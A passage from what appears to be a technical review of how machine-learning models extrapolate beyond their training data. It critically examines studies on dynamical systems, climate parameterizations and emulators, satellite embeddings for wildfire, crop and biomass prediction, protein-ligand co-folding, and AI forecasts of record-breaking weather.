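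In another system, the Ikeda map, large swings that had been rare became common after the tipping point. The network could predict the new behaviour reliably only if noise had already caused a few such swings in the training data. The successful forecasts therefore extended past the training period, but the training data often contained some information about the later states.

The jump to a distant state was harder to predict because the system moved to a pattern far from anything in its past. Patel and Ott suspect that a model trained only on data from before such a jump usually cannot predict what follows. Combining the network with a deliberately inaccurate physical model, the Lorenz equations with two constants doubled, worked much better, though neither gave useful predictions alone. Fewer than 1% of the 2,000 combined predictions missed the change, and the predicted behaviour afterwards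 was close to the truth, although the timing was again late.

When Patel and Ott chose the network's settings in the usual way, by picking those that gave the best short-term forecasts, the network missed the change even in the first Lorenz example. They got the successful results by also checking whether long simulations reproduced the typical behaviour in an older part of the record.

AIP's *Extrapolating dynamics with machine learning* (2023), a news summary of the study, suggests that such models may predict Earth's climate decades ahead. The study offers only limited support for this, because its simulated systems had 2 to 64 variables.

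### Feature splitting and a bound on extrapolation

Another approach is to learn from many versions of a system at once. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied models that give each version an embedding, often a single number *l*. The weights of the network for that version are

θ = θ_c + l θ_v

where all versions share θ_c and θ_v. Earlier studies had found that *l* often follows the real control parameter, such as the strength of heating, almost in a straight line. An engineer should then be able to predict an unseen version by extending *l* beyond its training values. In practice, such models usually needed new data from the unseen version.

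One reason is that a single number, *l*, has to control both the model's resting point and its local rates of change, which respond differently to ρ. At moderate values of ρ, the Lorenz system settles at a resting point with x = √(8(ρ − 1)/3) or its negative, so raising ρ from 7 to 25 doubles the size of x from 4 to 8. But ρ enters the equations for the system's local rates of change in direct proportion. If *l* also grows in proportion to ρ, so that the model gets these rates right, its resting point can move only very slowly or must level off. Trede and colleagues prove this for common types of network. The mismatch can stay hidden inside the training range, but the error grows outside it and can produce tipping points that the real system does not have.

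Feature splitting, the proposed remedy, gives each version two numbers. One changes only the weights that affect the local rates, and the other changes only the terms that shift the system without affecting those rates, so each number can follow its own curve. Two unrestricted numbers did not have the same effect, because each could change both the weights and the terms.

One test of feature splitting used the Selkov system, a model of how cells break down sugar. The training data came from versions of the system with a parameter *b* between 0.8 and 1.1, all of which settled to a steady state. As *b* falls towards 0.3, the system begins to oscillate and later becomes steady again. Models with feature splitting predicted both changes and did much better than models without it.

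For the Lorenz system, models were trained on ρ values from 5 to 22.5 and tested on values up to 35. Splitting had to be combined with a limit on how many weights the embedding could affect, since a real control parameter usually acts through only a few parts of a system. Models with and without this limit had similar errors inside the training range, but only those with it reproduced the chaos outside that range.

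A third problem affects models that jump from one time step to the next. Suppose a quantity shrinks at a rate *p*, and the model predicts it every 0.1 seconds. The correct multiplier for each step is

exp(−0.1p) ≈ 1 − 0.1p + 0.005p²

A model whose weights vary linearly with *l* can learn 1 − 0.1p but not the squared term. At p = 1 the difference is only 0.005. At p = 25 the correct multiplier is 0.08, but the model's is −1.5. Its prediction therefore changes sign and grows in size at every step, when it should shrink towards zero.

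Trede and colleagues use the missing term to limit how far a user should trust the model. With several variables, the multiplier becomes a matrix, Ĵ₀ + lĴ₁, and the estimated error is

R(l) = ½(Ĵ₀ − I + lĴ₁)²

where I is the identity matrix. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the reliable range contains the values of *l* for which the size of R(l) is at most ε. In the example, R is 0.005p², so a tolerance of 0.02 sets the limit at p = 2.

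The calculation needs no data from the new conditions, but it assumes that the model has learned the linear part correctly. It covers only the error from discrete time steps, so a prediction inside the range can still be wrong for other reasons. The theory also assumes that the control parameter enters the real equations linearly, or in another single form that a change of variable can make linear.

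Trede and colleagues say their method does not require explicit knowledge of the control parameter. This is true of training, but to predict an unseen version of the system in their tests, they fitted a curve relating the known parameter values to the learned numbers and extended it. A real forecast would need the parameter's future value, and the curve would have to hold at that value.

### Teaching climate models about a warmer world

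Global climate models often divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 km wide, too large to show individual clouds and storms. They approximate these smaller processes with formulas, which machine-learning models trained on more detailed simulations can replace.

Two early studies tested machine-learned parameterizations in warmer climates. The random forest in O'Gorman and Dwyer's *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) did poorly in the tropics of a climate 6.5 °C warmer than the one it was trained on. The neural network in Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine's *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) handled 1 to 2 °C of warming but made large errors at 4 °C. Later work found that forcing a network to obey conservation laws did not remove these errors.

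In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) rewrote a model's inputs so that their usual values would stay similar as the climate warmed. For example, they replaced specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, with relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum. Saturated air holds about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so a climate 8 °C warmer produces specific humidity values far above the training range. Relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1 in both climates.

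They also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant air rising from near the surface would be. They corrected the heat carried by evaporation for how far the air near the surface was from saturation, leaving a quantity that depends mainly on wind and air density. With these inputs, the model can treat a humid tropical day in the warm climate as similar to a humid day in the cold one. They used physical knowledge to define this similarity before training began.

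The main test used a simulated planet covered by ocean. The models were trained on a climate 4 °C colder than the reference and tested on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. The table gives their mean squared errors, including those on a cold planet with continents.

| Model trained in the cold ocean climate | Cold ocean | Warm ocean | Cold, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
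| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

With the original inputs, the neural network was much better than linear regression in the cold climate but almost three times worse in the warm one. More training on cold-climate data made its warm-climate predictions even worse. The warm climate was also harder to predict, since even a network trained on it had an error of 362. The network with rewritten inputs came fairly close to that error without training on any warm-climate data.

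Two common methods for preventing overfitting, dropout and batch normalisation, reduced the original network's error on the planet with continents from 1,098 to 258 but raised its warm-climate error from 2,167 to 3,225. A method that improves predictions for a new place can therefore worsen them for a new climate.

Even networks trained on data from both climates did better with the rewritten inputs in about 95% of cases. Beucler and colleagues also cite two neural networks, one for ocean currents and one for thunderstorms, that worked well in a warmer climate without rewritten inputs. They suggest that these networks relied mainly on velocities, whose usual values change little with warming.

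The correction for evaporation worked less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same rule. An earlier study, *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), found that rescaling humidity and the outputs left some errors, because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere. Beucler and colleagues tested each prediction separately. Inside a running climate model, each output affects later inputs, so errors could build up.

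### Emulators and local projections

A climate emulator is a fast model that approximates the results of a full climate model. It might use emissions to predict maps of temperature and rainfall. Many emulators learn from simulations that already include future emissions, so a test on another simulated future may not require much extrapolation.

Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*. They trained three emulators on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on later years and on two emissions scenarios up to 2100. One emulator, ClimaX, had been pretrained on a large collection of historical simulations. The table gives the change in error from randomly withheld pre-2015 data to the high-emissions scenario. Each range covers two climate models.

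| Emulator | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 2.7% to 3.9% lower | 4.7% to 7.2% higher |
| ConvLSTM | 3.4% to 4.6% lower | 3.5% to 6.7% higher |
| ClimaX | 6.3% to 8.2% higher | 6.9% to 8.4% higher |

ClimaX still had the smallest errors overall. The percentages are small, but all three emulators were already poor on the historical data. Agana Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the three had error scores between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators. A model that has learned little about the past has little accuracy to lose, so these results are weak evidence of how a good emulator would extrapolate.

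A simple linear model is a useful comparison for complex emulators. If a region has warmed by 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming, linear scaling predicts 3 °C of local warming when the world has warmed by 2 °C. Agana Navarro and colleagues cite a critique by Björn Lütjens and others suggesting that complex emulators can perform worse than such models because they may fit natural variability as if it were a response to emissions. In Beucler and colleagues' test, the simple model also held up better than a neural network with the same original inputs.

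Better training data may help more than a more complex model. In the thesis *On the theory and optimal design of emulators for climate impact assessment*, Womack (2026) repeatedly adjusted an artificial emissions scenario to make it as useful as possible for training. An emulator trained on one or two of these scenarios did better than one trained on six standard scenarios. The tests used simple and intermediate climate models. The method needs a simulator that can run any scenario, so it cannot add new conditions to historical observations.

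Downscaling turns the coarse results of a global climate model into local projections, such as rainfall in a particular valley. Benestad argues that researchers often test machine-learning methods for this task on the wrong problem. One well-known study used daily data from 1980 to 2005 for training and from 2006 to 2014 for testing. A model with many adjustable parameters should do well on such a test, but the result doesn't show how it would perform in a much warmer climate. Deep-learning methods can accurately reproduce a regional model's future rainfall, but, according to Benestad, only when their training includes simulations of future periods.

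Benestad also distinguishes downscaling weather, which predicts each day's rainfall, from downscaling climate, which predicts statistics such as the share of wet days and the average rainfall on them. Planners usually need the statistics, which are easier to predict than individual days. He says that established statistical methods can estimate them with far fewer parameters, yet many studies compare machine learning only with weaker methods.

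His criticism of the tests is convincing, but his case for the older methods is less so. He argues that they are more robust because mathematics is true everywhere and at all times. But the numbers in a statistical formula come from past data, and the relationship they describe can change as the climate warms. Both kinds of method need testing on the same simulated futures, with several climate models, to show which extrapolates better.

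## Tests on whole regions, years and chemical families kept out of training

Real places and years differ in ways that no simulator fully reproduces. A held-out group test uses these differences by keeping a whole region, period or family of cases out of training. For example, an engineer with bicycle records from five cities could train a model on four and test it on the fifth. As in the test on withheld hot days, the engineer also needs a comparison model, here one trained on part of the fifth city's records and tested on the rest. The gap between the two scores shows how much accuracy the first model lost by training only on other cities.

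### Predicting wildfires from satellite embeddings

Satellite embeddings suit this kind of test because most users never retrain them. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now publish embeddings of the Earth's surface as ready-made data. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations provides 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land for each year from 2017 to 2025. TESSERA, from the University of Cambridge, provides 128 numbers per square, though not yet for every place and year. A user keeps these numbers fixed, or "frozen", and trains only a small model that turns them into predictions. If the small model fails in a new region, the user can train another one there on the same embeddings to see whether the embeddings still contain the necessary information.

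In *When Local Gains Fail to Transfer*, Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026) tested whether such embeddings can distinguish land that later burned in a wildfire from nearby land that did not. Their main test used four fires from 2023: Rhodes and Evros in Greece, Cáceres in mainland Spain, and Tenerife in the Canary Islands. They sampled 5,000 burned squares and 15,000 unburned ones from each fire. The embeddings came from the year before the fire, so they could not contain any trace of it.

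For comparison, the researchers summarised three standard indices of vegetation and moisture with figures such as each index's median over the year. The small model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. They trained it either on other parts of the same fire ("inside") or on the three other fires ("elsewhere"). The table gives the AUC for each.

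| Fire | TESSERA, inside | TESSERA, elsewhere | AlphaEarth, inside | AlphaEarth, elsewhere | Indices, inside | Indices, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes | 0.825 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.606 | 0.681 | 0.632 |
| Evros | 0.853 | 0.674 | 0.850 | 0.681 | 0.742 | 0.718 |
| Cáceres | 0.824 | 0.697 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.662 |
| Tenerife | 0.958 | 0.793 | 0.969 | 0.793 | 0.887 | 0.831 |
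| Average | 0.865 | 0.690 | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.711 |

When the training and test data came from the same fire, both embeddings clearly outperformed the indices. Their AUC was 0.05 to 0.13 higher even when a count of cloud-free images was added to the indices. When the training data came from other regions, AUC fell by an average of 0.18 for TESSERA and 0.15 for AlphaEarth but only 0.06 for the indices, leaving all three at about 0.7. The indices were ahead on three fires and the embeddings on Cáceres, but on Rhodes and Tenerife the differences were within the margin of error.

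A developer who tested only inside each fire would have confidently chosen the embeddings but gained little or nothing from them in most new regions. Changing the small model did not remove the drop in performance. With boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, TESSERA scored slightly higher than the indices on three of the four held-out fires, but still well below its scores from tests inside those fires.

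Simple inputs can also fail badly. When Stark and colleagues gave boosted trees the indices together with the counts of cloud-free images, the AUC on Cáceres was 0.34, much worse than guessing. The trees had learned to rely on the count, which reflects the weather and the satellite's schedule rather than the land. Cáceres had almost twice as many clear images as the Greek fires.

### Whether the embedding or the rule fails

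The loss may occur because the embeddings lack the information needed in a new region, as happens in feature collapse, or because the rule learned elsewhere misuses information they do contain. To find out which, Stark and colleagues divided each area into blocks 5 km across and gave the small model labels from some of the new fire's blocks.

Eight local blocks, very roughly 2,000 to 4,000 labelled squares, were enough to restore TESSERA's lead over the indices on every fire. When models were trained on those blocks alone, TESSERA led by 0.12 on Rhodes and by 0.04 on each of the other fires. With sixteen blocks, it regained most of its full advantage. Adding 59,000 labelled squares from the other three fires made TESSERA's predictions worse, by up to 0.10 when the model already had sixteen local blocks.

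The embeddings therefore contained the necessary information. The loss looks like a relation shift measured in the embedding space, because embeddings that were associated with burning in one region were not associated with it in another.

The researchers also compared the rules directly. A logistic regression's weights form a vector that points in the direction in which predicted risk rises fastest. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the weights are (1, 0) in one region and (0.2, 0.98) in another. The cosine between these vectors is 0.2, so they are nearly at right angles. The first region's rule gives land with the embedding (3, 0) a score of 3 and land with the embedding (0, 3) a score of 0. The second region's rule gives them 0.6 and 2.94, which reverses the ranking.

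The cosine similarity between the weights learned inside a fire and those learned on the other three was between 0.12 and 0.22 for TESSERA and between 0.03 and 0.41 for AlphaEarth. On Rhodes, Stark and colleagues split TESSERA's local weight vector into a part parallel to the other fires' vector and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part alone gave an AUC of 0.594. The perpendicular part alone gave 0.837, close to the full vector's 0.843.

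The cosines are weaker evidence than they may seem. Two random directions in 128 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so small values are normal. The indices have only a dozen or so dimensions, where random cosines of 0.3 are common, so their higher values on some fires can't be compared directly with the 128-dimensional ones. Different weights can also produce similar predictions when inputs are correlated. The paper does not give the cosine between two models trained on separate halves of the same fire, which would be a useful check. The experiment with local labels does not have these weaknesses.

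Part of the change also comes from how the test defines its two classes. On Tenerife, almost all the burned land was pine forest, while the unburned sample included bare lava, shrubs, towns and coast. A model can do well there by recognising forest, but this works less well where much of the unburned land is also wooded. Stark and colleagues therefore say that the transfer scores reflect how similar the contrast between burned and unburned land is in the two fires, not how much information about fire an embedding contains.

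They conclude that the representation did not cause the failure. This is true in the sense that the embedding still contains the information. But an embedding in which the same rule worked everywhere would have avoided the loss, and the indices came closer to that. Greenness means roughly the same thing in Spain and Greece, whereas an embedding's training does not guarantee that its 128 numbers relate to fire in the same way in both countries.

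When the researchers restricted the learned rule by penalising large weights much more heavily, TESSERA's average AUC on new fires rose from 0.69 to 0.73. But its accuracy inside a fire kept improving as the model used more of the embedding's dimensions, so tuning the model on local data alone would have favoured a setting that was worse for new regions.

### A nearby fire one year later

Stark and colleagues used two more fires to test prediction over time. One burned on Mount Parnitha, near Athens, in August 2023, and the other around Varnavas, 12 km away, in August 2024. A model trained on the first fire and applied to the second used only information that existed before the second fire began.

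| Training data | TESSERA | AlphaEarth | Indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnitha, the nearby fire | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.649 |
| Best single fire from another region | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.790 |
| All four fires from other regions | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.772 |
| Parnitha and the other four | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.771 |
| Other parts of the Varnavas fire | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.814 |

With TESSERA, the model from Parnitha scored only 0.04 lower than one trained inside the Varnavas fire. The researchers conclude that one mapped fire in a region is enough to forecast which land there is susceptible to later fires, but that models from elsewhere can't be used in regions with no mapped fire.

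Their figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Trained on the four distant fires together, TESSERA reached an AUC of 0.765, almost as high as the 0.772 it reached when trained on the nearby fire. The highest score for any single training fire came from the indices trained on Evros, in the far north-east of Greece, although nobody could have known in advance that Evros would be the best choice. Inside the Varnavas fire, TESSERA had no lead over the indices to begin with.

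In the reverse test, AUC fell much further, by 0.29, when a TESSERA model trained on Varnavas was applied to Parnitha. The Varnavas area also contains only 20 blocks, and TESSERA's AUC within it varied with how the researchers divided them, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A loss of 0.04 on one pair of fires is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that such models stay accurate from year to year.

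### Crop yields in the United States and Argentina

Models of crop yield, like models of fire, can fail in a new region. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) predicted crop yields for whole counties, using either AlphaEarth or more ordinary inputs from satellite images and weather records, such as the crop's peak greenness and monthly rainfall. The table shows R² for random forests predicting soybean yields. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average of the test yields.

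| Test | AlphaEarth | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US, withheld combinations of state and year | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| US, withheld years | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Trained in the western Corn Belt, tested in the east | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Trained in the eastern Corn Belt, tested in the west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Trained in the US, tested in Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

AlphaEarth did slightly better than the ordinary inputs on new years but much worse in new regions. In Argentina its squared error was more than three times that of predicting the average Argentine yield, and its R² was negative in each of the six years tested. The ordinary inputs also did poorly there. Their R² within single years ranged from −0.29 to 0.30, so much of their overall score probably came from telling high-yield years from low-yield ones.

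AlphaEarth also failed between two halves of the same farming region, so distance cannot be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues plotted the embeddings of eastern and western counties in two dimensions and found two largely separate groups, which overlapped only for counties near the boundary. Such plots can exaggerate separation, but this one suggests an input shift as well as a possible relation shift. A random forest trained on eastern counties would have had to make predictions from western embeddings unlike any in its training data, and random forests cannot continue a trend beyond that data.

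The researchers suspect that AlphaEarth's training is partly responsible. Google trained it to reproduce elevation and the strength of gravity, which are fixed features of a place, and to match locations with Wikipedia articles about them. The embedding may therefore contain a lot of information about where a field is, which a yield model can use as a shortcut within the regions it was trained on. Nobody has tested this by retraining AlphaEarth without those data.

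AlphaEarth's use of calendar years may add to the problem in Argentina, where soybeans grow across the New Year, so one embedding covers the end of one crop and the start of the next. Stewart and colleagues warn that yearly embeddings can be less informative where planting and harvest fall at different times. Crop timing could not explain the failure within the Corn Belt.

Averaging may also discard useful detail. Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the relevant squares in a county. When they trained on county averages and predicted yields for individual corn fields, AlphaEarth's R² was 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary inputs. For winter wheat it was −0.18, compared with 0.20. Stewart and colleagues cite a test on land-cover images in which richer summaries than a plain average cut the loss between regions by more than half.

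The outcome also depended on the task. For mapping how intensively farmers till the soil, AlphaEarth inputs gave better results than the ordinary inputs when the model was trained in the west and tested in the east (0.43 against 0.21), but worse results when it was trained in the east and tested in the west (−0.35 against 0.11). For mapping cover crops, the two kinds of input did about equally well in new regions.

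### Forest biomass

AlphaEarth did better at estimating biomass, the mass of living vegetation above ground. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation*, Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues (2026) trained models on labels from 11 countries and regions around the world, then repeated the training with one continental region left out each time. The labels came from GEDI, a NASA laser instrument that measures vegetation from orbit. The ordinary inputs included satellite images, radar, terrain and a map of canopy height. The table gives typical errors in tonnes per hectare.

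| Test region | Ordinary inputs, region left out | AlphaEarth, region left out | AlphaEarth and extra map data, region left out | AlphaEarth, region included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 40.8 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| South America | 42.4 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 25.6 |
| South Asia | 79.3 | 99.3 | 80.9 | 69.8 |

Leaving a region out of training always made AlphaEarth's predictions worse. In Africa and South America they were still much better than predictions from ordinary inputs, but in South Asia they were 25% worse than those predictions. Adding land cover, slope, slope direction and map coordinates removed nearly all of this gap. The excess error occurred only in high-biomass forests. Sialelli and colleagues checked several explanations, including terrain and how far the embeddings had shifted from the training data, but none accounted for it.

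The small model had not been trained on these regions, but the AlphaEarth embedding had been trained on satellite data covering the whole world. Its training targets included GEDI's measurements of canopy height, which are closely related to the biomass labels. The researchers removed validation and test points that coincided with AlphaEarth's published training locations. Even so, the embedding had learned how the height of African forests relates to their appearance from space. This helps someone mapping biomass in Africa, but the experiment does not show that AlphaEarth can extrapolate to a continent absent from its training data.

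AlphaEarth also lost little accuracy over time. Models trained on 2020 labels had errors on the 2020 test data of about 52 tonnes per hectare with ordinary inputs and 51 with AlphaEarth. Training on 2019 labels raised these errors to 59 and 52. Together with the yield results, this suggests that AlphaEarth works better on new years than on new places, although one year is a short gap. Stewart and colleagues cite a similar pattern for AlphaEarth and another set of embeddings in predictions about cities.

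### Wildfire risk in Australia and why the results differ

AlphaEarth's most favourable result in a new region concerns wildfires, as does its least favourable comparison with simple indices. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping*, Zhuang, Hobeichi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from Victoria, Australia, to identify 1 km squares where a satellite had detected fire between 2017 and 2025. They compared AlphaEarth embeddings as inputs with 22 physical variables, such as rainfall, slope, wind speed and distance to a road. Both generally gave AUCs above 0.92 on withheld squares within Victoria.

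The researchers then applied the models unchanged to eight other areas. AlphaEarth's AUC was about 4% higher around Canberra than in Victoria, and about 2% lower west of Sydney. At these two sites, the AUC for the physical variables fell by about 25% on average, which would reduce an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.69. AlphaEarth's losses grew as the climate became less like Victoria's, and were larger in tropical and subtropical Queensland and larger still in the dry country around Alice Springs.

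The timing of the inputs differs from that in the Mediterranean study. Zhuang and colleagues averaged each square's embeddings over 2017 to 2025, the years in which the fires occurred, so the average includes images taken after a square had burned. A burn scar probably looks much the same near Canberra as in Victoria, so a model that partly recognises scars would transfer well without being able to predict new fires. About 28% of the burned squares came from 2020, a share that the researchers link to the "Black Summer" fires of 2019–2020, and several models that received each year separately gave 2020 unusually high weight. The researchers did not separate data from before and after each fire, which they acknowledge would help to test this. They saw some overlap between their maps and the area that burned in January 2026, but they describe this comparison as a plausibility check, not a formal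 test.

The training data also differ in variety. Victoria covers about 227,000 square kilometres, from wet mountain forest to semi-arid plains, while the blocks around each Mediterranean fire cover about 2,000 square kilometres or less. The biomass models had labels from several continents. A rule that works across varied land is less likely to depend on local details. Stark and colleagues found some support for this on a small scale. Training on three fires instead of one raised AlphaEarth's average AUC on a new fire by about 0.08, but TESSERA's by only 0.01.

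How well embeddings appear to perform in new places also depends on the inputs they are compared with. The Mediterranean study compared them with a few vegetation indices, which still worked well in new places. The Australian study used 22 variables, many of them describing the local climate, and these worked badly. Rainfall and temperature vary smoothly across a map, so a flexible model can use a particular combination of them to identify a district, much as AlphaEarth may identify a farming region. Embeddings can therefore outperform such variables in a new place more easily than they can outperform vegetation indices alone.

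Finally, biomass is close to something that AlphaEarth learned to reproduce, while crop yields and burned areas also depend on seeds, soil, ignition and wind. This may best explain why AlphaEarth transferred well to Africa and South America, but by the same reasoning it should have transferred well to South Asia too. No study has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so their relative importance is unknown.

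### Proteins, ligands and similarity to the training data

Tests in chemistry can be finer-grained, because researchers can measure how closely each new case resembles the training data. Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, fits into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

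In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 structures that entered the archive after 30 September 2021, when the training data of four leading models ended. Because many new entries closely resemble old ones, the researchers searched the older data for the closest match to each test structure. Their similarity score multiplies the share of the binding pocket that matches by how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the score is 40 out of 100.

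Earlier tests used cruder definitions of "new". One common rule counts a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found that many proteins pass this test even though they have the same fold, the same pocket and the same way of binding a ligand as a protein in the training data. A rule based on the ligand's chemical structure has a similar flaw, because it counts a ligand as new even when a different molecule in the training data sits in the same pocket in nearly the same position.

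Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that a family of materials nominally absent from the training data may still lie inside the part of the embedding space that those data cover. For example, if a researcher withheld every compound that contains potassium but left similar sodium and rubidium compounds in the training data, a good score would show that the model can interpolate between related elements, not that it can handle unfamiliar chemistry.

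In Runs N' Poses, a prediction counts as a success if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions and its contacts with the protein are accurate. Two ångströms, or two ten-billionths of a metre, is slightly more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms. All four models succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates for the 90 least familiar ligands in the collection, those with similarity scores below 20. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand.

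| Model | Success of its most confident prediction | Average success over all 25 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

*Pearl* (2025), a paper that introduces a competing model, reports a 74.4% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on the whole collection. The two papers may score success differently, so the gap is only approximate. The ranking within the table is also uncertain, because AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 differ by one ligand.

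The models' own confidence helped little with these unfamiliar cases. Compared with choosing one of 25 predictions at random, choosing the most confident one improved AlphaFold 3's result by about 3 percentage points but made Protenix's and OpenDDE's slightly worse. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines a different signal, whether a model's 25 predictions agree with one another.

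An average over the whole collection hides most of this weakness. A version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark on the testing site Polaris contains 2,073 structures, of which 1,470 have similarity scores above 50 and only 76 have scores below 20. A model that succeeded on 90% of the structures scoring above 50 and 40% of the rest would average about 75%. The Pearl model raised the overall success rate to 85.2%, but Walters reports in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* that it and other recent models still perform poorly on complexes unlike their training data.

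### What the models fail to learn about new ligands

The models probably struggled more with placing a ligand in a position they had not seen, even in a familiar pocket, than with unfamiliar proteins. Among test structures with similarity scores between 30 and 40, Škrinjar and colleagues found that the protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence, and more than 80% of the pocket, with its closest match. The models usually found the right pocket. This fits the first form of embedding risk, in which a model treats a new case as too much like an old one, although the study did not examine the models' embeddings.

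The models did better on cofactors, helper molecules that cells use with many different proteins, because the archive shows them in many different pockets. They also did better on relatives of amino acids and nucleotides, the building blocks of proteins and DNA. Most successes at low similarity involved these two groups of molecules. As with the Atlantic and Pacific storms, this looks like transfer from elsewhere, since the training data included the ligand in many other settings even though the particular combination was new. Typical drug-like molecules appear in far fewer structures.

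Boltz-2, a successor to one of the four models, was trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries to the training data. When Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated similarity for the new cutoff date, more of the test structures fell into the familiar groups. But Boltz-2 did not appear to do better than its predecessor on structures that remained unfamiliar.

Checks of physical plausibility were not a reliable warning either. Among otherwise successful predictions, about 67% of those with similarity below 50 passed checks on geometry and energy, compared with 72% of those above 50, a difference within the margin of error. A variant of Boltz-1 that steers predictions towards physically possible arrangements passed many more of the checks, but its success still depended on similarity to the training data. Similarly, in the storm experiment, forecasts that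 broke a physical balance could still predict a storm's strength.

Unlike that experiment, Runs N' Poses does not retrain the models with and without the relevant structures, so it cannot rule out that dissimilar cases are simply harder. The researchers addressed part of this objection by showing that the trend persists across binding pockets of different sizes and that the models show no bias towards small or large ligands. They also checked whether a few much-studied proteins were responsible for the trend. The largest group in the collection contains 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme. The trend remained when they kept only one structure from each group of similar ones.

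A large study of a single protein is more favourable to the models. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with newly measured structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. The co-folding models AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 received only the protein's sequence, but put 90% to 92% of 489 ligands in the right part of the pocket. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a known protein structure, did so for 80%. The paper concludes that co-folding can accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in training.

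The 90% figures use a looser standard than Runs N' Poses. The centre of the ligand need only be within 2.5 ångströms of its true position, so a molecule could be back to front and still count as correct. By that standard, the result agrees with Škrinjar and colleagues' finding that the models usually locate the right pocket. The new ligands also all bind to the same protein, so knowing its usual pocket helps considerably. The result shows that a model can be more useful than the conventional alternative on new ligands for a well-studied protein, even if it would do poorly when both the ligand and the pocket are unfamiliar.

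## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather provides a natural held-out test for AI weather models, because the correct forecast for a place can be a temperature higher than any in the training data for that place. In 2026, researchers used such records to test these models and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Three AI models against a physics-based forecast

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES. HRES is a high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts calculates from physical equations.

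The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these records are not all separate events.

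Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts have an implicit limit near the most extreme values in the training data. They argue that HRES has no such limit because physical laws still apply in unprecedented weather.

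In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved, told Tandon that the three AI models, which are deterministic like FourCastNet, belong to an older generation.

### Why record days alone are misleading

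Deterministic models are usually trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Even an ideal forecast of that average looks too low if a test includes only the days that turned out to be extreme.

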